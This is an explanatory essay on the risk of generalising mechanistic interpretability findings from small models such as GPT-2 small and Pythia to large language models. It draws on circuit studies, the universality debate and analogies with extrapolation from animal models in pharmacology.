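# Overgeneralisation from small-model interpretability studies to claims about large language models

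## What small-model interpretability studies are, and when a claim outruns them

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which internal computation, or *mechanism*, produces a given behaviour in such a program. Researchers often study a small model because it is cheaper and easier to take apart. Abstracts and reviews can then present the result as a fact about language models in general. Whether this wider claim is justified depends on which network the researchers studied, what they did to it and what they measured.

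### Inside a language model

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The *parameters* are the adjustable numbers in this calculation, and they start at random values. During a *training run*, the training program feeds the model a large batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. It may repeat this more than a hundred thousand times. A single number, the *random seed*, determines both the starting values and the random order of the data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a *model instance* by its architecture (the layout of the calculation), its starting parameters and its training data. A second training run that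 differs only in its seed therefore produces a different instance.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises that list in a series of *layers*. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision as

$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$

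where $h_i^l$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ from a feed-forward network. An *attention head* moves information from earlier tokens to the current one: it gives each earlier token a weight and copies material mostly from those with the highest weights. The feed-forward network works on each token separately. After the last layer the model turns the final token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Because each component makes its contribution by addition, a researcher can remove one contribution, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the calculation run on.

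The simplest research instrument is the *probe*, a second, small model that a researcher trains to read some property off the language model's internal numbers without altering the language model. To look for sentiment, for instance, the researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the language model, records the numbers at some layer, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and checks it on fresh sentences. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that high accuracy shows the information is present but not that the model uses it.

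To learn which information a model uses, researchers have to intervene. In an *ablation*, they disable a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do. *Activation patching* is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the second while overwriting one chosen value with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that value carried information about the landmark. Repeating the swap across the whole model shows where such information sits, but it doesn't locate anything the two prompts share, such as the English language or the fact that the sentence concerns a location. Copying values from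 a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not shows which values are sufficient to restore it. Copying in the other direction shows which values are necessary for the behaviour, and this can identify different components.

A study that succeeds ends with a *circuit*: a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out the mechanism.

### One circuit in one model

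*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found such a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a reader would complete with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

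Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues traced most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Induction heads detect the same repetition less directly, using the output of previous token heads. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, so that the name mover heads copy the remaining one, "Mary", to the output. Negative name mover heads lower the score of the correct answer, perhaps as a hedge against mistakes. Backup name mover heads do little until a researcher knocks out the ordinary name movers, and then compensate so well that the margin between the two names falls by only 5%.

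The account is good but incomplete. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its average margin between the names. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, some sets produced a discrepancy that was, coincidentally, also 87% of the original margin. The circuit therefore leaves out some of what the full model can use for the task. The researchers also did not break the feed-forward networks down into components.

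A *small model* is one far less capable than the leading models of its time, so what counts as small changes. A model with 7 billion parameters would have counted as large in 2019 and counts as small now, which makes a parameter count more useful to a reader than the word "small". A one-layer model trained from scratch on sums can have well under a million parameters. GPT-2 small has about 120 million, and the smallest Pythia models fall between the two. Pythia is a *model family*, a set of models of several sizes released together with a shared design and training recipe. Trott studied four of its sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Many openly available models have around 7 billion, and the largest open models of 2026 have about a trillion, some eight thousand times as many as GPT-2 small.

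### Four widths of claim

The *scope* of a claim is the set of models, tasks and conditions it applies to. One can state Wang and colleagues' finding at four different scopes.

| Width | The finding at that width |
|---|---|
| This model instance | On sentences from 15 templates, GPT-2 small picks the indirect object mainly through 26 attention heads, which detect the repeated name and copy the other one. |
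| This family | The GPT-2 models, from 0.12 to 1.5 billion parameters, pick the indirect object through heads of these kinds. |
| Transformers trained on text | Transformers trained on text pick the indirect object through heads of these kinds. |
| All language models | Language models find the indirect object by detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. |

Interventions in GPT-2 small are enough to support the narrowest wording of the claim, and Wang and colleagues carried them out. The claim still has to mention the templates, because Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold for the prompts the researcher used and don't show how the model behaves on others. Wang and colleagues' results support this warning. They added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time ("Mary had a good day"), and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

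A claim about the family needs the same interventions at the other sizes. It also needs several seeds at each size, to distinguish the effects of the design from those of a single training run. The Pythia models make this possible, and Trott could compare nine seeds at each of four sizes. For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues' original paper includes what they called a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, which has about 0.35 billion parameters. They again found a small number of heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour. This is limited evidence against wording the claim to cover the whole GPT-2 family.

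To support a claim about transformers trained on text, a researcher would have to sample several model families from different developers, across a wide range of sizes, and give some reason to think the sample resembles the rest. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a study of how models compare numbers, partly meets this standard. It covers models from several families, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, but the largest is still about a hundred times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Trott also observes that the field has not agreed on what a representative sample of language models would look like.

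The widest wording covers language models that are not transformers. These include state space models, some of which have no attention heads. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares mechanisms across such architectures. A claim about kinds of heads cannot apply to a model without heads, so the finding has to become a claim about the algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, output what remains. Supporting that claim would take evidence of the same steps in models with different architectures. The sentence in the table is also a *generic statement*, which describes a kind of thing without saying how many of that kind it applies to. It leaves open whether all language models do this, or most, or the ones that people have studied, so a counterexample does not clearly refute it.

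*Overgeneralisation* is stating a finding with a wider scope than its evidence supports, whether or not the wider claim later proves true. Suppose someone had written in 2022, with only the GPT-2 small result as evidence, that transformers find indirect objects with these heads. That would have been an overgeneralisation even if every transformer examined afterwards had turned out to contain them. Wang and colleagues did not make this claim. Their title specifies GPT-2 small, and the widest statement in their abstract, that the work is evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible, is about the prospects of the method. Other researchers have since tested the circuit in further models.

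### What "small to large" can hide

The usual objection to a broad claim based on small models is that they differ from large ones. They can differ in more than size, and evidence that a finding holds despite one difference may not show that it holds despite the others.

Size alone may limit how far a finding generalises. GPT-2 small and a trillion-parameter model both learned to predict text, but the larger model has more layers and heads and may do the same task in a different way. The direct remedy is to look in larger models for the mechanism found in the small one.

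Training data is a separate issue from size. A *synthetic-task model* is trained from scratch on artificial data, such as sums or game moves, with no ordinary text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) by a strategy built on Fourier transforms, where a person would carry. Enlarging this model would not help establish whether a model that learned arithmetic from web pages does anything similar, because the enlarged model would still be trained only on artificial data.

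A claim can also outrun the evidence about a single model if it misinterprets what was measured. For example, a probe can find information that the model may not use. Trott measured how much attention heads direct to the preceding token, and says that this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for establishing what a head does. How well GPT-2 small does on the sentences about Mary and John also depends on the measure. The 99.3% figure is how often the model scored the right name above the other one. The average probability it gave to the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which sorted the model's answers into right and wrong on its own run of the task, put the accuracy at 79.7%. "GPT-2 small can identify indirect objects" is a fair summary of any of these numbers, but a reader who sees only the summary will not know which number it is based on.

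Suppose a researcher trains a small model on sums, finds that a probe can read the running total from its internal numbers, and concludes that large language models understand arithmetic. That conclusion crosses all of these gaps. Repeating the experiment in a bigger model trained on sums would help with the gap in size, but that model still wouldn't have been trained on text, and a probe's ability to read the total still wouldn't show that the model understands arithmetic.

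### The universality hypothesis

Much of this caution would be unnecessary if the *universality hypothesis* were true. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) conjectured that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture. If different networks learn the same features and circuits, a careful study of one would carry over to the others, much as a biologist can study cells in general because different species share the same basic parts.

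Olah and colleagues offered the idea as one of three deliberately speculative claims. They compared these to Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong. Their evidence came from image models of several designs, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, in which they had found detectors for curves and for places where fine and coarse detail meet. They called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that a proper test would have to describe several features closely, show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and show the same pattern of connections between them in each. They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but could not say whether such simple visual features were typical or exceptional.

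Language-model researchers began assuming universality before anyone had established whether it holds. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) remarks that work on attention heads often implicitly assumes certain kinds of universality, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) still describes the degree of universality as an open problem. Rai and colleagues note that many studies of features and circuits used only toy or small models. If those studies' findings are universal, they transfer to large models that nobody has examined. Otherwise, each model and each task will need separate work. Olah and colleagues also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons transfer and others do not. Each broad claim would then need its own evidence, because the general hypothesis would not be enough to support it.

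A small model can be useful as a source of hypotheses even if its circuits are not universal. Wang and colleagues defend their choice of model this way, comparing it to the model organisms of biology, whose study leads to discoveries beyond a single species. From the circuit in GPT-2 small, a researcher can predict that a larger model will have late heads that copy names and earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name, and that ablating either group will shrink the margin between the names. Any of these predictions can fail. Because Wang and colleagues already knew what a name mover looked like when they examined GPT-2 medium, they could see that some of the heads in its place were doing something else.

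## What justifies carrying a finding from one model to others

A researcher can use a circuit found in GPT-2 small as a guide to what to look for in a larger model. To use it as evidence about a model nobody has examined, the researcher also needs some reason to think the two models are alike in the relevant respects. Trott argues that the field has no agreed account of what would count as such a reason, and proposes a preliminary one.

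### A sample without a population

Trott borrows psychology's distinction between *idiographic* research, which describes an individual case, and *nomothetic* research, which looks for generalisations across many. Nomothetic researchers can't examine every case, so they study a sample and draw conclusions about the population it came from. A pollster can say who belongs to the population and how people got into the sample, but interpretability researchers can seldom do either for models. Their cases are model instances, and because even training with a new random seed produces another, the number of possible instances has no obvious limit. Trott argues that the existing models are a poor guide to the rest because most developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes, not to cover the range of possible designs.

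It is also unclear what would count as finding the same circuit again. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model are "noun phrase heads", which link words such as "quick" and "brown" to the noun "fox". If someone retrained the model from a different seed, there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Only a more abstract description could apply to both models. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty because no two brains are identical, so they compare cells by properties such as gene expression, connections and firing rate. Trott proposes five ways in which two circuits might correspond, which the table applies to the imaginary noun phrase heads.

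| Respect | A claim of this kind |
|---|---|
| Function | All the models examined contain heads that link adjectives to their nouns. |
| Position | These heads sit about halfway through the layers of each model. |
| Development | These heads appear once a model has trained on about 2 billion tokens. |
| Relation to other parts | These heads sit in the layer directly after heads that attend to the previous token. |
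| Configuration | The parameters of these heads fall in the same region of the space of possible values. |

Trott thinks two circuits must match in function to count as doing the same thing, but need not match in other respects. Matches in those other respects make the identification more convincing, and a mismatch can be informative, particularly if it accompanies another difference between the models. Circuits can also match in some respects but not others. In Trott's experiment on Pythia, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar points in training but in different layers.

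Even comparing function needs care, because researchers use words like "circuit" and "mechanism" for the results of different interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out this problem and recommends that researchers state the *estimand*, the precise quantity a method targets. Suppose one team calls a head a name mover because ablating it lowers the score of the right name, and another team uses the term for a head in a different model because it attends to names. The teams have measured different things, so they haven't yet shown that the models share a mechanism.

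Researchers can use Trott's list to specify what kind of correspondence they are claiming, but not to predict which claims will turn out true. Trott suggests that it would be a sign of progress if researchers could classify models in a way that predicted which pairs share mechanisms, and in which respects.

### Objections to the search for generalisations

A researcher could answer that interpretability is idiographic, meaning that it only aims to describe particular models. Trott accepts that generalisability would then stop being a concern, but thinks the field's practice suggests a broader aim, since researchers such as Olah have made universal circuits a goal. They also have a practical motive, because Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if circuits mostly differed from model to model, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing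 every year". This is a fair description of the field's ambitions, but an individual study needn't share them. An account of one widely used model could be valuable in itself, and its authors wouldn't need to argue that their findings apply to other models, provided their title and abstract named the one they studied.

If software could find the circuits in any new model within hours, researchers might not need to generalise from the models they had already studied. Trott would still want a theory of what makes two models alike, partly because such a theory is itself a form of understanding, and partly because researchers would need a vocabulary to make sense of so many separate circuit descriptions. These are scientific reasons, and a developer who only wanted to know whether one model was safe to release could do without the theory.

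Critics could also object that Trott's test case, a very simple kind of head in a single model family, is too easy. Trott chose an easy case because if findings did not carry over even there, they would be unlikely to carry over in harder cases. A more practical objection is that most developers don't release models trained with different random seeds or checkpoints from partway through training, so outsiders can't make most of the comparisons. Trott concedes this, but adds that a question doesn't become less important because the evidence is hard to get. Some comparisons are possible with Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family, and studying where heads are located doesn't require checkpoints.

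### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have argued about this kind of inference for much longer than interpretability researchers have. Toxicologists test substances on rats when they can't ethically test them on people, and then have to decide whether the results hold for people. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, set out what such an inference requires. The animal and the human must share causal properties, those properties must be connected with the effect, and there must be no causally relevant difference between the two species. The last requirement is difficult because a shared function doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. Bats and butterflies both fly, for example, but their wings evolved separately. LaFollette and Shanks argue that researchers can't know whether a relevant difference exists before testing on people.

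Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. To apply a finding from rats to humans, one has to know that rats resemble humans in the ways that matter, but learning this seems to require the same knowledge about humans that one hoped to get from the rats. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) gives a schematic version. Suppose that X causes Y in population A through an intermediate step Z, and someone wants to know whether X causes Y in population B. They could check that X causes Z and that Z causes Y in B, but then they would have their answer from B alone, and A would be redundant.

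Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small. If a researcher confirms each step of that circuit in a large model, the evidence that the large model has it comes from the large model itself. The GPT-2 small study only helped the researcher decide where to look.

One could instead assume that findings carry over until there is evidence that they don't, a policy Steel calls simple induction. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott observes that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they know of no differences that would block it.

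Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the model organism, step by step. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the result. The most useful stages to compare are late ones that carry every earlier influence, because any earlier difference should show up there.

Khosrowi's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that come from mould. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments in mice did not find this effect. People exposed to aflatoxins had more liver cancer, but the same populations had high rates of hepatitis B, which also causes it. Toxicologists therefore compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the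 laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. Researchers concluded that the rat was the better guide to the effect in humans, without having traced the poison's whole path through the human body.

Two systems can match at the stages researchers compare and still respond differently. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, a drug that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell has the same sequence in humans as in the monkeys tested first. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe for the monkeys, and it set off a runaway immune reaction. One suggested explanation is that the type of cell behind the reaction carries CD28 in humans but not in monkeys, so humans had a second mechanism in addition to the one researchers had studied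 in monkeys.

### Comparative process tracing in networks

Networks are in some ways better suited to Steel's method than people are. Reiss (2017) describes the circle as arising when the target differs from the model in important ways and is less accessible. Anyone with enough computing power can ablate or patch any component of an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. The obstacle is the amount of work. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the number of patching experiments grows with the square of the number of components, so a model with ten times as many components would need about a hundred times as many. A shortcut would therefore be valuable even for open-weight models. The circle remains for closed models, whose internal values outsiders can't see, and for models that nobody has trained yet, and a claim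 about "language models" covers both.

Comparing two models at a single stage is enough only if that stage is a bottleneck, meaning that once a researcher holds it fixed, changes to earlier stages no longer affect later ones. Transformers have few bottlenecks because each component adds its output to a running total, so what an early attention head adds can bypass any later head. The last token's vector after the final layer is a bottleneck, but comparing two models there amounts to comparing their answers.

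An earlier bottleneck is less complete. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so "Mary" can influence the prediction at the end of the sentence only through heads that act at the last position. A researcher can check what those heads attend to in any transformer without tracing the rest of the circuit. Wang and colleagues made roughly this kind of comparison in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and found a difference.

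A match there would have been harder to interpret, because the larger model could identify the repeated name by a different route and still direct its late heads to "Mary". Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, raises a general form of this worry. Steel's method lets researchers infer that X promotes Y in the target, but not how, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results. That conclusion may be enough for a toxicologist who wants to know whether a poison causes cancer, but interpretability researchers usually want to know the mechanism.

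As Russo explains, Steel's formal argument also requires that the routes from X to Y do not conflict, with some promoting Y and others suppressing it. This condition already fails in GPT-2 small, where name movers and negative name movers work against each other. A researcher who found counterparts of both in a larger model would still not know which group has the stronger effect.

Khosrowi's own criticism of comparative process tracing is less of a problem for open models. He argues that the method can't support *predictive* extrapolation, where researchers have observed neither the suspected cause nor its effect in the target, if their only evidence from the target is quantitative data gathered without intervening. Interpretability researchers can intervene in an open model. Much of their work is also what he calls *attributive* extrapolation, where researchers have observed both the suspected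 cause and its effect and want to know whether the two are connected. For example, they can see that a large model completes the sentence with "Mary" and want to know what causes it. His criticism applies more directly to forecasts of how next year's models will behave.

### What a count of models can support

A researcher who cannot say why models should be alike can still examine several and count. Suppose someone has defined a population of models, drawn *k* of them at random, tested each one reliably for a mechanism and found it every time. If a share *p* of the population has the mechanism, the chance of this happening is $p^k$. A common convention is to rule out every value of *p* that makes the chance less than 5%. The smallest value left is

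$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/k}$

If every model tested has the mechanism, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of models that have it is 5% after one model, 37% after three and 78% after twelve. Raising the bound to 95% takes 59 models. If one of the twelve models had lacked the mechanism, the bound would have been about 66% instead of 78%.

The formula treats every model as a fresh piece of evidence. Models from one family share a design, a training recipe and often their data, so the second and third members are likely to agree with the first. A standard correction from survey sampling replaces the number of models *n* with an effective number,

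$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$

where *m* is the number of models from each family and *r* is the correlation between members of a family. If *r* is 0, relatives are no more alike than strangers. If *r* is 1, they always agree, and each family counts as one model. The table assumes a value of 0.8 for illustration. Putting a fractional number of models into the formula for the bound is an approximation.

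| Models examined, all with the mechanism | Effective number | Lower bound on the share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 unrelated models | 3 | 37% |
| 12 unrelated models | 12 | 78% |
| 12 models in families of 4 | 3.5 | 43% |
| 36 models from one family | 1.2 | 9% |
| 200 models in families of 4 | 59 | 95% |

Trott compared 36 Pythia instances. A sample like this can reveal a lot about Pythia, but it is little better than a single model as evidence about other families. With *r* at 0.8, adding more Pythia models would never raise the bound above about 9%. Pharmacologists apply the same principle to animals. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* argues that agreement between distantly related species is stronger evidence than agreement between close relatives, because each species differs from humans in its own way and they are unlikely to mislead in the same direction.

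The correlation *r* is the weak point of this calculation. Researchers can't estimate it from a study in which every model has the mechanism, because the estimate requires some models that lack it. Anyone applying the correction to such a study therefore has to take *r* from elsewhere or assume it.

The models researchers study are also far from a random sample. Researchers cannot select closed models, and among open ones they tend to choose those that are convenient, well documented and already familiar to colleagues. Sharkey and colleagues report that the vast majority of mechanistic work has covered just three kinds of network: convolutional image models, text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. Drawing models at random from a public repository might not help much. The repository probably holds many modified copies of a few popular models, so the draw would mostly produce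 small models and near-duplicates. Someone interested in the most widely used systems would want a sample weighted by use, which would represent a different population and could give a different answer.

The bounds are therefore not valid estimates for any published study, but they indicate how much evidence would be needed under ideal conditions. Even if a model were drawn at random and tested without error, finding the mechanism in it would not rule out that 95% of the population lacks it. The bounds also describe only what share of models have the mechanism, not which ones. If 78% of models have a mechanism, every leading model could still be among the 22% that do not.

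In some sciences, a single sample is enough. A chemist who has made water from hydrogen and oxygen once doesn't test 58 more samples, because chemists have good grounds for thinking that one sample of hydrogen behaves like another. The calculation above applies when researchers have no such grounds. If they understood what makes a mechanism change or stay the same between models, they could rely on fewer models and would know which differences to sample across.

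### Why a mechanism might change with size or design

Spare capacity is the most general reason a finding from a small model may not hold in a large one. A small network has few attention heads and short vectors, so one component often has to serve several purposes. Sharkey and colleagues note that individual attention heads, like neurons, can respond to several kinds of feature. A larger network has room for a separate component for each job, for stored answers that a smaller one must compute, or for two methods that run side by side and are combined. A method that suits a small model because it is compact may have no advantage in a large one. But the larger model might also use the compact method, with the extra capacity used for something else.

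Larger models may use some of that room for more backup components like GPT-2 small's backup name movers. If so, an ablation may have little effect even where the original mechanism is present, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it is missing. Pharmacologists met a similar problem with compactin, the first statin. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recounts that compactin had virtually no effect on cholesterol in rats, although it lowered cholesterol substantially in dogs and monkeys. The drug did interfere with its target enzyme in rats, but their livers made more of the enzyme, which cancelled the effect.

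Khosrowi has a formula for an effect that depends on a further variable, and it fits this case:

$\Delta Y / \Delta X = b + gW$

In his example, X is a reduction in class size, Y is how well students do, and W is the quality of the teachers, which affects how much smaller classes help. In a network, X could be the output of the name movers, Y the margin between the names, and W the strength of the backup heads. To predict the effect of an ablation in a large model, a researcher would have to measure W in that model and also know that *b* and *g* are the same in both models. The obvious way to check *g* is to run the ablation in the large model, which leads back to the extrapolator's circle.

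Design can matter independently of size. Arithmetic is a clear case, because tokenisers divide numbers differently. GPT-2's tokeniser cuts long numbers into pieces of uneven length, Llama 2's cuts them into single digits, and Llama 3's takes up to three digits at a time. A model that receives single digits can line up units with units and tens with tens, while one that receives uneven pieces first has to work out which digits each piece contains. The two are therefore unlikely to add in exactly the same way.

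Attention also varies between models. GPT-2 marks each token's position by adding a learned list of numbers to it, whereas Pythia builds the distance between tokens into the way its heads compare them, so a head that attends to the previous token must find it differently in each family. GPT-2's feed-forward networks can use the output of attention heads in the same layer, but Pythia runs the two in parallel, so the same pair of steps takes two layers. Some newer models restrict many of their heads to a window of recent tokens. This would make no difference to a short sentence about Mary and John, but in a long document a restricted head couldn't copy a name from the first page, and the model would have to pass the information along in stages or use unrestricted heads.

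Most people use models that have also gone through post-training, further training that teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason at length. GPT-2 and the standard Pythia models had none. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering may carry out in text several steps that a small model has to complete internally, so a circuit for the internal version would explain less of the larger model's behaviour. But post-training starts from the parameters of an existing model. Biologists are more confident in carrying a result between two species when they inherited the relevant mechanism from a common ancestor, because evolution can only modify what is already there. By the same reasoning, there is more reason to carry a finding from a model to its post-trained version than between models that different developers trained from random starting values, however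 similar their designs.

### Why mechanisms might converge

The main reason to expect different language models to develop similar mechanisms is that nearly all of them are first trained to predict the next token of human text. A simple operation that helps with this task would be useful to any of them. Trott recommends looking first for mechanisms closely tied to sequences of tokens rather than to human concepts, and gives induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, as a promising candidate. The argument is plausible for simple operations with few alternatives. It is weaker for complicated tasks, because a shared training task explains why models acquire the same ability but not how they carry it out.

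The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) predicts that the internal representations of models will become more alike as the models get larger and train on more data. Trott suggests that if this is correct, larger and better models might also converge on similar mechanisms. This doesn't follow from the hypothesis alone, since two models could represent names in the same way but use different attention heads to choose between them. The prediction also weakens the case for generalising from small models. If resemblance increases with size, a finding in one very large model may carry over well to another, but a model with 120 million parameters would be among the least representative.

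These arguments conflict, and none of them is quantitative. Spare capacity could produce new mechanisms or leave the old one unchanged, and nobody can say in advance how strongly a shared task limits the ways of doing it. Whether a finding carries over may well depend on the mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* concludes that some circuits are universal but that many are specific to a model or a task. Theory suggests that simple operations on tokens are more likely to be universal than elaborate ones, but a researcher with a new circuit from GPT-2 small could not deduce whether a model with 7 billion parameters has it too. Finding out requires repeating the interventions in the larger model, allowing for backup components that might hide the result.

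## Case history: explanations of in-context learning

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, a capable model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:" will continue with "dry". Two well-known explanations came from studies of very small models. The first is that in-context learning comes from induction heads, which researchers first described in transformers with two layers and no feed-forward networks. The second, based on models trained only on regression problems, is that transformers learn from the prompt by a form of gradient descent. Several teams have since tested both explanations in models with billions of parameters.

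### How an induction head works

Suppose a model is given "Mrs Dursley thanked Mrs", where each word is one token, and has to predict the next token. Two attention heads in different layers work together.

1. A previous token head in an early layer acts at "Dursley". It attends to the token before, "Mrs", and adds a record of it to the list of numbers for "Dursley".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, acts at the second "Mrs". It compares "Mrs" with the records at earlier positions, finds a match at "Dursley" and gives that position most of its weight.
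3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from that position, which raises its score as the next token.

If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the mechanism needs two layers because B and the second A share no information until the first head supplies it. The rule works for any A and B, so researchers can look for induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence twice in a row. On the second pass through the sequence, a head that attends to the token that came next the first time is doing *prefix matching*. If it also raises that token's score, it counts as an induction head.

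### The 2022 hypothesis and its evidence table

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying couldn't achieve this, since the word "dry" appears nowhere in the prompt about opposites, so the paper proposed a looser rule in which a head finds something earlier in the text that resembles A and predicts something that resembles what followed it.

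"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning through the model's *loss*, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. Text gets easier to predict as a model sees more of it, so the paper compared the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th. A *token-loss difference* of 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

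The study covered 34 transformers, each trained once. Some had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward networks, and the "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues made six arguments.

Olsson and colleagues' first argument concerned timing. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a narrow window early in training, and in the same window the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. For the second argument, they changed the attention calculation so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models with this change showed the same rise, which ordinary one-layer models never did. The third argument came from ablation. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the token-loss difference, and in small attention-only models these heads accounted for almost all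 of it. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models.

The fourth argument used examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads that passed the random-sequence test also performed more abstract tasks. One helped with translation. Another directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type when given lines such as "March snake: 0", where the label 0 stood for a month followed by an animal.

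For the fifth, Olsson and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the parameters of a small attention-only model and argued that the same steps could operate on more abstract information. They also noticed that GPT-2 seems to have a second way of producing the same behaviour, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after that one. Their own models could not do this because they don't add position information to the lists of numbers that represent tokens. So even literal copying can have different mechanisms in different model families.

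The sixth argument extended the conclusion from small models to large ones. Olsson and colleagues graded the combined evidence as follows.

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

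This table makes the scope of the evidence unusually clear, and the abstract calls the evidence for the hypothesis about large models "preliminary and indirect". Later papers sometimes omit this limitation. For example, *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating these heads "wipes out most in-context learning", without mentioning the size of the models.

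### Inferring the mechanism from smooth trends

The sixth argument is based on measurements that look alike at every model size. All the models with more than one layer go through the abrupt change, gain roughly the same amount of in-context learning and form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues asked at what size the switch would happen if large models used a different mechanism, and why none of the measurements would show it.

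The measurements may have been unable to show that large models work differently from small ones. The token-loss difference is nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, a result Olsson and colleagues list among their unexplained curiosities. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, and a measure that starts at the 50th token misses it. Ten pairs of opposites take up only about 40 tokens if each word and punctuation mark is one token, so a model could learn the task before the measurement begins.

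The evidence on timing is also weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only about 15 of each full-scale one, and changes that happen at different times are more likely to look simultaneous when there are fewer snapshots.

Olsson and colleagues themselves raised the alternative they considered most compelling. Larger models have more heads, which might form other cooperating pairs during the same window. Above some size, these pairs could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. They graded their extrapolation from small models "Analogy" for large models and advised caution about extending it across many orders of magnitude. That grade seems right, because extrapolation can't replace the missing ablations.

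### Tests in larger models

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, looked for induction heads in OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They estimated each head's importance on 14 language tasks, then removed heads starting with the least important. With five examples in the prompt, average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads. A small set of heads scored well on both prefix matching and copying, and these overlapped with the important heads. The researchers took this as support for Olsson and colleagues' argument but did not claim a causal link, since they had not removed the induction heads separately.

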